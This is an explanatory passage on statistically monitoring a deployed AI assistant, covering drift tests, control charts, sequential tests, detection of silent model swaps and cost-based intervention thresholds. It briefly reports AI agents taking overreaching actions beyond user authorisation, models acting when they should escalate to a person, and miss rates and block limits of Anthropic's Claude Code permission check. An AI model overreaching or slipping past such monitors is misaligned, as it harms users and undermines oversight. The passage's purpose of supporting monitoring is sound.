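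The agency can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a number such as the length of a reply, without sorting the replies into groups. The test compares the share of replies up to each length in the two samples, and the test statistic is the largest gap between those shares. With 20,000 replies in each sample, a gap of 1.4 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. If 50% of replies used to be under 100 words and 52% are now, the test will detect the change even though no enquirer would notice it.

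Text needs a different approach, because two replies can use different words to give the same advice. Kernel tests start with a function *k* (the kernel) that scores how similar two texts are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then

MMD² = average *k* within the old replies + average *k* within the new replies − 2 × average *k* between old and new.

If the two sets come from the same source, an old reply resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. The agency can find out how large a value chance could produce by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating the result each time.

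The kernel determines which changes the test can find. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the method to AI agents, with a kernel that only checks whether an agent chose the same tool in the same situation. The MMD is then zero only if the agent's pattern of choices is exactly the same. Some kernels can detect any difference in text if the samples are large enough, but *Model Equality Testing* (2024) warns that they may miss differences when samples are small. Another option is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. But "you qualify" and "you do not qualify" can have similar embeddings, so the test could miss the change that matters most to an enquirer.

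All these tests assume that the cases are independent. If one person sends six messages about the same claim, the test counts them as six separate pieces of evidence and is too likely to indicate a change. The tests are most useful for showing staff where to look. If one topic has become more common, for instance, the agency could read more of the replies on it.

### A control chart for wrong answers

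To find out whether the assistant makes more mistakes, the agency has to count mistakes. Factories have done this for about a century with control charts, which show each day's count next to a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the upper limit as

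λ + 3√λ,

where λ is the expected count. For the agency's daily sample, that is two wrong answers. (For simplicity, this assumes that the staff catch every error.) The limit is 2 + 3√2, or 6.2, so the chart raises an alarm when the staff confirm seven or more wrong answers in one day.

For example, if an assistant gives 20,000 answers a day and 1% are normally wrong, staff might check a random 200 each day and raise an alarm when they find seven or more wrong answers. With no change in the assistant, this causes a false alarm about once every 221 days. If the error rate doubles to 2%, staff will find an average of four wrong answers a day, and each day has an 11% chance of reaching seven. Detection therefore takes about nine days on average, by which time the assistant will have given about 1,800 more wrong answers than usual.

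Setting the alarm at six errors would detect a change sooner, but it would also cause a false alarm about every 60 days. The chart has no lower limit, because three standard deviations below the average of two is less than zero, so it cannot show that the assistant has improved or that the reviewers have stopped finding errors.

The chart works less well for harmful answers, which turn up in the sample only once every five days. Under the same rule, two in one day would trigger an alarm. False alarms would come about every 57 days, and the agency would still need 16 days on average to detect a doubling in the rate of harmful answers.

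These figures are also correct only if the baseline is exactly 1%, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%. If the true rate was 1.4% all along, false alarms will come every 41 days instead of every 221. If it was 0.7%, false alarms will be very rare, but a doubling will take 41 days to detect. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, describes a way to widen the limits so that false alarms are as rare as intended with 90% probability, though this makes detection slightly slower.

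Clustered errors also cause false alarms. If wrong answers always come in pairs but still average two a day, a false alarm occurs about every 53 days. Regular patterns, such as harder questions on Mondays, have the same effect, so the agency may need a separate baseline for each day of the week.

The error count on the chart depends on the reviewers as much as on the assistant. If the assistant's error rate doubles while tired reviewers catch half the share of errors they used to, the count stays the same. Adding known errors to the outputs under review can reveal this drop in detection.

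### Adding up small changes

The daily chart ignores everything that happened before today. Counts of 3, 5, 4 and 6 on four successive days would raise no alarm, although they average more than twice the expected number. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of the excess:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

Here *x*ₜ is today's count, and *k* is an allowance that the agency subtracts every day. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later decline. When the total exceeds a limit *h*, the chart raises an alarm. The textbook chapter gives a formula for the allowance, which depends on the acceptable average and the average that the agency wants to detect quickly:

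*k* = (4 − 2) / ln(4/2) = 2.9.

With *h* = 6, the four days look like this:

| Day | Wrong answers | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.1 + 5 − 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.2 + 4 − 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.3 + 6 − 2.9 | 6.4 |

The chart raises an alarm on day four, though no single day reached seven. One favourable example proves little, because a lower limit would make any chart faster. A fair comparison needs both the average delay and the average time between false alarms. Software such as that of Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts*, calculates these by treating the running total as a set of states and working out the probability of moving from one to another. For the agency's two charts, the averages are:

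| True error rate | Days to an alarm, daily count | Days to an alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 221 | about 400 |
| 2% | 9 | 6 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

If the error rate doubles, the cumulative sum detects it three days sooner than the ordinary chart, so about 600 fewer people get a wrong answer. It also raises false alarms only about half as often. It has no advantage for large jumps, which show up in a single day's count. The textbook chapter shows the same pattern for a process that normally produces four faults per sample. A rise to five takes an average of 73 samples to detect with the ordinary chart and 30 with the cumulative sum, but a jump to ten takes 2.4 and 2.6 samples respectively. Many users therefore run both charts. The agency could do the same, but it should then expect a false alarm as often as about every 140 days.

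The six-day delay is the average for a chart that is at zero when the error rate doubles. A chart that has been running for months may already be partway to its limit, so the real delay is usually a little shorter. Bourke's *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* notes a recommendation to measure performance from a running chart for this reason.

A cumulative sum can track other quantities too. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, mentions a study that applied one to the MMD to look for declining performance in AI that detects COVID-19 from audio recordings. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes charting how often clinicians disagree with a model grader. An alarm on such a chart could mean that the grader, the clinical system or the patient population has changed, so somebody has to investigate all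 three. Like the agency's chart, it needs a steady supply of human verdicts. If staff take a week to confirm errors, every delay in the table grows by a week.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Instead of keeping a chart, the agency could run an ordinary significance test every evening and raise an alarm whenever the *p*-value falls below 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. But if the agency tests each day's answers separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

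False alarms also build up if the agency tests all the answers collected so far each evening, though more slowly, because successive results share most of their data. The chance of at least one false alarm still reaches about 25% after 20 evenings and 37% after 100, and if the agency carries on for long enough, a false alarm is practically certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the effect in simulated data, using a standard confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. The limit met this target when they calculated it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as the data came in, the share of runs with at least one error soon went above 10%.

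The agency could make each test stricter so that the false alarm probabilities add up to 5%. One scheme gives day *i* a share of the total proportional to 1/*i*². On day 30, the *p*-value would have to be below about 0.00003 to raise an alarm. This limits false alarms but also makes real changes hard to detect, partly because it ignores the overlap between successive tests.

### Sequential tests and e-values

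Sequential tests allow the agency to look as often as it likes. One way to understand them is as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The agency starts with an imaginary £1 and stakes everything each day on the error rate having doubled. The bet pays according to how much more likely the day's count *x* is with an average of four errors than with an average of two. The agency's money is multiplied by

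2ˣ / e².

Counts of 3, 5, 4 and 6 turn the £1 into £1.08, £4.69, £10.15 and finally £87.94. If the error rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the agency cannot expect to make money, however long it plays. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £*c* is then at most 1/*c*. If the agency raises an alarm at £20, which happens on day four in this example, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the assistant, even if it checks every evening.

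Statisticians call the agency's money an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. This bet is also a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that researchers have since applied such tests to two British scandals, the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol and the murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman.

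The agency loses money on the bet as long as the assistant works well, which delays detection of a later change. After 30 ordinary days, the agency would typically have about a hundred-millionth of a pound, and if the error rate then doubled, it would need about four weeks to reach £20. The cumulative sum avoids this delay by starting again whenever the agency has less than its original £1. Apart from a change of scale, it adds up the logarithms of the same bets. It can detect a change quickly whenever it happens, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee, so false alarms come about every 400 days.

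Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, which is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. The agency could set δ to 0.0025 to make that average at least 400 days. This bound holds for any valid sequential test, including tests that make fewer assumptions than the Poisson bet. The Poisson bet assumes a known baseline and independent errors, so if wrong answers come in clusters, the agency can win money even if the assistant hasn't changed.

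### Testing for a harmful rise in errors

A long-running test will eventually detect even a tiny increase in errors, so the agency should decide how much of an increase it can tolerate. Podkopaev and Ramdas build this into their test. They calculate an upper confidence limit for the original error rate and a lower one for the current rate, and raise an alarm when

lower limit now > upper limit at baseline + tolerance.

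The lower limit stays valid no matter how often the user recalculates it. The method also works if verdicts arrive late or in batches, but it cannot raise an alarm until they arrive.

One test raises an alarm only when a model's error rate rises far enough. Researchers tried it on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, using several kinds of distorted images. Only one distortion, which includes moving the digit within the picture, consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm, although it looked the least harmful to a human eye. A test that looked for any change in the images could have raised an alarm for all the distortions.

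These guarantees require a lot of data, especially when errors are rare. The upper limit of the agency's baseline is 1.4%, so with a tolerance of half a percentage point, the lower limit for the current rate would have to exceed 1.9%. If the error rate doubled to 2%, the staff would need to read answers for more than a year to show this, even if every answer they counted came from after the change. They would need less data with a larger baseline sample or a bigger change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that for a related method, the expected detection delay falls as the increase in errors gets larger.

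One version of the test allows the error rate to vary over time, which is more realistic, but it tracks the average since monitoring began. After 100 days at 1% and 30 days at 2%, that average is only 1.23%, so the agency would have to restart the test regularly. The cases would still have to be independent, because the guarantee doesn't cover clusters of related errors.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines this kind of test with prediction-powered inference, so the agency might need fewer human verdicts if it has an informative grader.

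### Conformal martingales and WATCH

Conformal test martingales also use bets, but require no assumption about how errors are distributed. The method scores how strange each new case is, for example by the distance between a model's prediction and the true outcome, and ranks that score among those of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the bettor cannot expect to profit, but the bettor wins if high scores become common. "Martingale" is the mathematical term for the bettor's money in a fair game.

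Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, convert the rank into a *p*-value between 0 (the strangest case so far) and 1, and multiply the money by

1 + ε(*p* − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the bettor profits from strange cases, but a single one multiplies the money by 1.5 at most. Reaching 100 times the original stake, which keeps the false alarm probability at or below 1%, therefore takes at least 12 cases.

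A standard martingale raises an alarm at any change in the data, even a harmless one. WATCH is designed to avoid this by running two martingales. The first uses only the inputs, while the second also uses outcomes. When the first detects a change, the second gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age.

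| What happens | Input martingale | Main martingale | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat younger patients arrive | Detects a change | No alarm, after adapting | Harmless shift in inputs |
| Much older patients arrive than the model has seen | Detects a change | Alarm | Shift in inputs too extreme to adapt to |
| A new microbe makes children severely ill | No change | Alarm | The relation between age and sepsis has changed |

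In a test on US medical spending data, the researchers introduced a harmless change after 500 cases. The standard martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction ranges had become more reliable, while WATCH adapted to the change and raised no alarm. WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect harmful changes in three datasets. The earlier risk-tracking test took 537 to 803 with the same false alarm probability and its tolerance set to zero.

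The speed has a drawback, because the bettor can also win when predictions become unusually good. An alarm from WATCH is evidence of a change, but staff still have to check whether the error rate has risen. WATCH also needs an outcome for each case, and none of these experiments involved a language model. When 99% of answers are right, a right-or-wrong verdict gives the bettor little information. The benefits agency would probably need a finer score, such as a rating of how serious each mistake is.

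Early versions of the paper also left out an assumption. The proof holds only if new cases don't depend on the order of earlier cases, though they may depend on which cases occurred. Prinster and colleagues added this assumption after they found a counterexample with only three observations. They say their experiments are unaffected because the assumption holds for the kinds of change WATCH tests for. It could fail at the agency if one wrong reply led the same person to send a series of confused follow-up questions.

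### Silent changes in a supplier's model

The assistant may run on a supplier's model that the agency reaches through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The supplier could replace the model without telling anyone. The fixed test questions might reveal this if the answers got worse, but a direct test of the model can detect the change faster.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses only the first token of a reply, meaning the first word or part of a word. Some APIs report the probability the model assigned to each possible first token. The agency would send the same prompt many times, average these figures, then repeat this later. A shuffling test, like the one for the MMD, then shows whether the gap between the two averages is larger than chance would produce. Requesting one token at a time keeps the cost low, but the method works only if the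 supplier reports the probabilities.

*Model Equality Testing* needs only the text of the replies. It compares samples from the API with samples from a trusted copy of the model, using a kernel that counts the positions where two replies have the same token. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider used a compressed version of a small model, the test usually detected it less than 20% of the time. It also found that two genuine copies of the same model could look very different because the providers ran them on different software. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that takes one reply per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy, then checks whether the API reply's rank among the local replies is consistent with chance.

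*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for honest differences between providers. It raised no false alarms on 26 honest services and could detect that a provider had substituted another model in 10% of requests. The test took a few hundred requests and cost cents. With only 26 honest services tested, the false alarm rate could still be up to about 11%, by the rule of three. Substitution in a smaller share of requests would be much harder to detect.

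The agency cannot test against a trusted copy if the supplier does not share the model. It would have to save replies from the live model during the baseline period and compare later replies with them. If the test detected a change, that would show only that the model was different, perhaps better. Even if the test found no change, the assistant could still have a fault in its instructions or its link to the payment table.

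A test can also focus on one kind of behaviour. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequential test with an adjustable tolerance. In trials on toxic language and translation quality, it detected changes with hundreds of prompts. The agency could apply it to how often the assistant tells people that they don't qualify. Such a test needs an automatic score for the behaviour, and any error in that score carries over into the result.

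### Testing many groups at once

Problems in small groups can disappear in the overall average, so the agency may want a separate chart for each language, benefit or type of household. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) does this with cumulative sums that track, for example, the share of cancers a model finds in each group of patients. But if the agency keeps 20 charts and each gives a false alarm every 221 days, staff will get a false alarm about every 11 days.

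The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted false alarm probability by the number of tests. With 20 topics and a limit of 5%, a topic raises an alarm only if its *p*-value is 0.0025 or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it controls the expected share of alarms that are false. The agency would sort the 20 *p*-values from smallest to largest, compare the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075, and so on, and raise an alarm for every topic up to the last one that meets its limit. If the smallest values were 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest were above 0.05, this method would flag three topics and Bonferroni's only one. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg method assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, and it does not correct for repeating the procedure every evening.

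The same method is useful when nobody knows in advance what might have changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) has a language model read about 20 pairs of replies from two versions of a system and describe a difference. A second step tests each description on replies that the model has not seen, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the share of false discoveries. Without new replies, the test would be circular, because any two small sets of text differ in some way. The agency could use this after an update to find changes that its own measures don't cover, such as the system starting to tell people to phone the office.

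No correction can make up for a lack of data in a small group. With about two Welsh answers in the daily sample, staff would find only about two errors in five days even if 20% of Welsh answers were wrong. If they read 20 Welsh answers a day and raised an alarm at two errors, they would have a 93% chance of detecting the problem on the first day. But they would also get a false alarm about every 59 days and have only 180 readings a day left for everyone else.

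## Choosing the threshold for intervention

A chart alarm is evidence that the assistant's error rate has changed. The agency still has to decide whether the change is bad enough to act on and what to do. An intervention threshold is the level of evidence or risk, set in advance, at which the agency takes a stated action.

### The cost rule

Every intervention costs something, and so does leaving a harmful answer alone. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is harmful, *L* the loss that intervening would avert, and *C* the cost of intervening. On average, intervening pays when

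*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

A three-minute review by an official costs the agency about £2. If a harmful answer costs the person who receives it £400, an answer is worth reviewing only when the chance that it is harmful exceeds 2/400, or 0.5%. That is five times the average, since 0.1% of all answers are harmful. Reviewing every answer would cost £40,000 a day and prevent £8,000 of harm.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves an equivalent rule for an AI agent choosing between acting on its own decision and asking a person. The agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − *C*/*L*, which is 99.5% with the agency's figures.

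The calculation so far assumes that review always prevents the harm, but officials miss errors and can't always reach the enquirer in time. If review prevents only 70% of harms, reviewing a harmful answer saves £280 on average instead of £400. The threshold then rises to 2/280, or about 0.71%, so fewer answers are worth reviewing.

Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the threshold for software that reads invoices and bank statements, assuming that every reviewed item has a fixed chance *r* of being wrong after review. The threshold is then *r* + *C*/*L*. If 0.3% of the answers that officials review end up harmful, whatever the assistant wrote, the agency should review only answers whose risk of harm exceeds 0.8%.

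The threshold also depends on the subject. A wrong opening time might cost someone a £5 bus fare, so checking it is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 40%. For a deadline, where an error might cost someone a £4,000 claim, the threshold is 0.05%.

### Where the cost rule breaks down

The rule depends on the probability that the model is right, and AI models' estimates of that probability are often wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that consistently overestimating or underestimating it raises the expected loss. They had eight language models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and passing the case to a person. The models were right in 75% to 80% of cases on average, but they passed cases on as rarely as if they were right in 76% to 97%.

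The models also acted at different levels of certainty. When given an accuracy figure for each prediction, GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the figure reached about 53%, and GPT-5-nano only once it reached about 91%. Switching models can therefore change an organisation's threshold unintentionally.

In another test, the researchers stated that a mistake was four times as bad as asking for help, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Another model made almost no wrong choices after training to calculate the expected loss step by step, but its share of correct choices fell to about 84% without the accuracy figure. Newer models may do better, but anyone who lets an agent decide when to ask for help should measure the threshold it applies.

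Large, irreversible losses cause a different problem for the cost rule, which treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing £400 million as equal to losing £400 for certain. The agency can repay £400 but cannot undo the publication of every claimant's address. It also cannot measure such a small probability. It would need about three million actions without an incident to show, by the rule of three, that the rate is below one in a million.

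Giving such losses a very high weight may not help much, because the rule then sends nearly everything to a person. Turan treated letting through one of the most dangerous actions as 50 times worse than a needless check. For 125 mostly difficult actions by a coding agent, the best policy by this measure was to refer almost all of them to a reviewer. Turan notes that the ratio was a choice and that a lower one would have given a different policy.

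A common solution is to handle irreversible actions separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent asks a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. Even a confident agent therefore has to ask before it deletes a file. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People would still review an action if it is irreversible, novel or likely to have a large impact, or if the system has low confidence in it.

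Harms to people's rights are hard to express in money. If the agency sets *L* to the size of the payment at stake, it will check answers about large claims and neglect small ones, although £30 a week may matter more to someone with no other income. Saving staff time also wouldn't justify giving Welsh speakers worse answers than everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a human in the loop above a certain value or for vulnerable people.

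Unfair outputs can also be hard to recognise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat spotting them as a detection task, like spotting inaccurate outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses their example of a hiring tool that selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness, but the overseer or a supervisor often has to judge whether the outputs really are unfair. If ten women and ten men apply, three women and four men get an interview. A random draw of seven applicants would include three or fewer women half the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but someone would still have to decide whether the difference was justified.

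### Ability and willingness to raise an alarm

When the probability of harm is known, the cost rule shows whether an alarm is worth raising. In practice, an overseer or a program has only imperfect evidence and must choose how strong that evidence has to be before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory describes the consequences of that choice.

The agency's program might give every answer a suspicion score, with the scores of acceptable answers forming one bell curve and those of harmful answers forming another further to the right. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is called *d′* and measures how well the program tells harmful answers from acceptable ones. Because the curves overlap, no cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful answers and raises more false alarms, but *d′* stays the same.

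The position of the cut-off is the criterion, which measures willingness to raise an alarm:

*c* = −½[Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)].

*H* is again the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. A criterion of zero means that misses and false alarms are equally likely, a positive one means reluctance to raise an alarm, and a negative one means readiness to raise one. The agency's flagging program (*H* = 80%, *F* = 10%) has a criterion of 0.2, and the equally able overseer that was quicker to object (*H* = 99%, *F* = 58%) has one of −1.3.

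Better evidence or training can raise *d′*, while an instruction to be more careful may only move the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* examines shifts in the criterion among AI overseers. An overseer given a longer account of how a system reached its answer could reject more correct answers without becoming worse at spotting errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that evaluations of AI-assisted decisions usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, so they can miss a change in how much evidence people require.

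The best cut-off depends on how common harm is and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for it. In the agency's case, an answer deserves an alarm if its score is at least *β* times as likely to come from a harmful answer as from an acceptable one, where

*β* = (acceptable answers / harmful answers) × (cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss).

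There are 999 acceptable answers for every harmful one. A false alarm costs £2. If reviewing a harmful answer always prevents the harm, a miss costs £400 and a hit costs £2, a difference of £398. So *β* is 999 × 2/398, or about 5. Evidence of that strength raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.5%, the same threshold the cost rule gives.

If a change in the law made 1% of answers harmful, *β* would fall to about 0.5. The agency should therefore lower its cut-off when it expects more errors, for example in the weeks after parliament changes the payment rates.

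### How many alerts staff can handle

Hit rates and false alarm rates do not show how much work a threshold creates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises using the number of actions and how often the problem occurs to convert these rates into the number of cases people will have to review. The table does this for two settings of a program that screens the agency's 20,000 daily answers, 20 of which are harmful.

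| | Sensitive setting | Selective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 18 | 16 |
| Other answers flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Alerts a day | 418 | 96 |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |
| Review time a day | 21 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Harmful answers not flagged | 2 | 4 |

The sensitive and selective settings have similar *d′* values, 3.3 and 3.5, so they differ mainly in how readily they raise an alarm. The sensitive setting catches two more harmful answers a day before they reach people, but staff have to read another 322 answers.

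Whether this is worthwhile depends on the reviewers. Two harmful answers among 322 is a rate of 0.62%. This is above the 0.5% threshold for perfect review, so the extra alerts would be worth reading. It is below the 0.71% threshold that applies if review prevents only 70% of harms, in which case the agency should choose the selective setting. Adding the cost of review to the cost of the remaining harm gives these daily totals:

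| | Sensitive setting | Selective setting | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review prevents every flagged harm | £1,636 | £1,792 | £8,000 |
| Review prevents 70% of flagged harms | £3,796 | £3,712 | £8,000 |

The differences between the settings are small, and either is much better than no program. But the agency's staff have only ten hours a day for reading, enough for 200 of the 418 alerts at the sensitive setting. If they picked these at random, they would see about nine harmful answers, compared with 16 at the selective setting. The selective setting would also leave them about five hours for a random sample.

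Staff may also read alerts more attentively when one in six is real than when one in 23 is, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. An agency that has twice as many reviewers, and whose reviewers catch a high share of seeded errors, could reasonably choose the sensitive setting. Reid and colleagues recommend defining a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and level of risk. If cases exceed that load, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers.

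A good detector may still not be worth using when acting on an alarm is expensive. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors that raise an alarm when a robot seems about to fail. In one test, a monitor caught 87.9% of failures with a false alarm rate of 7.25%, but it would have been worth using only if that rate were below 1.01%. Even if it had caught every failure, the limit would have been only about 3%. By the same reasoning, the agency's program at a 90% hit rate would be worth using up to a false alarm rate of about 12.5%, even if review prevented only 70% of harms, because a needless review costs only £2.

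### A real trade-off in Anthropic's permission check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the company made this choice for the automated check that replaces most permission requests in Claude Code. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured the error rates with and without the second stage.

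| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action is dangerous and goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up. The slower stage cut the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but the check missed more dangerous actions.

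The slower stage made the check better at telling overreaching actions from harmless ones, as well as less willing to block. The signal detection measure of this ability, *d′*, rose from about 2.9 to 3.6. If Anthropic had instead raised the filter's cut-off until it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the filter would probably have missed about 40% of overreaching ones under the bell-curve model, compared with 17% with the slower stage.

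Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how common overreaching is, which Anthropic does not report. If one in 10,000 actions is an overreach, adding the slower stage is worthwhile as long as a missed overreach does less harm than about 7,800 needless blocks. That seems plausible if the overreach deletes a test file, but not if it deletes a customer database. Anthropic describes the check as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

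The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any actions that nobody noticed.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task without involving a person, so a false alarm normally leads to one retry. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If no person is available, the process ends. The limit of three is meant to catch a sudden burst of blocked actions, and the limit of 20 is meant to catch a slow accumulation.

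Counts of blocked actions are useful only because false alarms are rare. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions if the false alarm rate were 8.5%, and after about 5,000 if it were 0.4%.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an updated version of the check missed 7% of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Both limits on blocked actions stayed the same, but when either is reached, Claude Code now goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

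The 7% and the earlier 17% come from different tests, so they do not show that the check has become better at stopping overreaching actions. Anthropic also gave no new figure for how often the check blocks harmless actions, so it is unclear how much of any improvement comes from blocking more actions overall. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks. But if the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each would have a block even if every action were harmless.

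Anthropic uses a fixed rule instead of a probability for some actions. The check is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so users who want to do this must turn the check off or run the command themselves. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Investigate, restrict or stop

Reviewing one answer is a cheap intervention. Broader ones cost more and need stronger evidence. Suppose that having officials answer an enquiry instead of the assistant costs £6. If the assistant were switched off completely, officials could not keep up and many people would go without advice, so the cost might average £12 per enquiry. With a loss of £400 per harmful answer, the cost rule gives a threshold of 1.5% for handing a topic to officials and 3% for switching the assistant off. (For simplicity, this assumes that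 officials do no harm themselves.)

The agency can write these limits into a table, together with triggers for single events that are too serious to wait for a trend.

| Action | After a single event | On a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate: staff read more answers on the topic | One confirmed harmful answer | An alarm on either control chart |
| Restrict: officials take over the topic | A second harmful answer with the same cause | More than 1.5% of answers on the topic are harmful |
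| Stop: the agency switches the assistant off | One reply that reveals another person's claim | More than 3% of all answers are harmful, or staff can no longer measure the rate |

The agency also has to decide whether to require proof of harm before it intervenes or proof of safety before it lets the assistant continue. If one of 200 answers on a topic is harmful, the confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 2.8%, which doesn't establish whether the true rate is above or below the 1.5% limit. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm only if the lower end of the interval exceeds the limit, so the assistant would carry on. Lonkar proposes letting software work without review only if the upper end is below the limit, and by that standard officials would take over the topic. It makes sense to require proof of safety where the harm is severe or permanent, and proof of harm where staff can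 easily correct mistakes.

Lonkar also argues for a separate limit on each critical kind of error. On any weighted average of several measures, one system can score higher than another and still be worse on the most important one. For example, if the assistant becomes quicker and more polite, its overall score could rise while it gets more deadlines wrong.

When an alarm goes off, the agency may not know whether to investigate first or restrict the topic straight away. Doctors have a similar choice between testing a patient and starting treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this choice. Doctors withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the upper one, and test if it is between the two.

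As an example, suppose a topic receives 500 enquiries a day, and *p* is the probability that a fault is making 10% of the answers harmful. A fault would cause £20,000 of harm a day, and handing the topic to officials would cost £3,000. An official could find out for certain by reading 100 answers, at a cost of £200, but the result would take six hours, a quarter of the day. The expected costs for the day are:

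| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | £20,000*p* |
| Investigate, then restrict if there is a fault | £200 + £7,250*p* |
| Restrict at once | £3,000 |

Doing nothing is best if *p* is below about 1.6%, and restricting at once is best above about 39%. Between these values, the agency should investigate first. If the result were available immediately, the upper threshold would be 93%, so a slow investigation is a reason to restrict at a lower *p*.

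### Why to set thresholds before the data arrive

The people responsible for a system have reasons to excuse a bad result. If 1.8% of answers on a topic are harmful and the limit is 1.5%, a manager who is short of staff may decide that 2% is a more sensible limit. Lonkar therefore wants the limits fixed before anyone sees the test results, and not relaxed afterwards. If no cut-off satisfies all the limits, the software does not qualify to work without review.

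If someone tries 50 cut-offs on the same answers and keeps the best, the result will usually overstate how well that cut-off works, because part of its success is luck. Lonkar recommends choosing the cut-off on one set of cases and checking it once on another.

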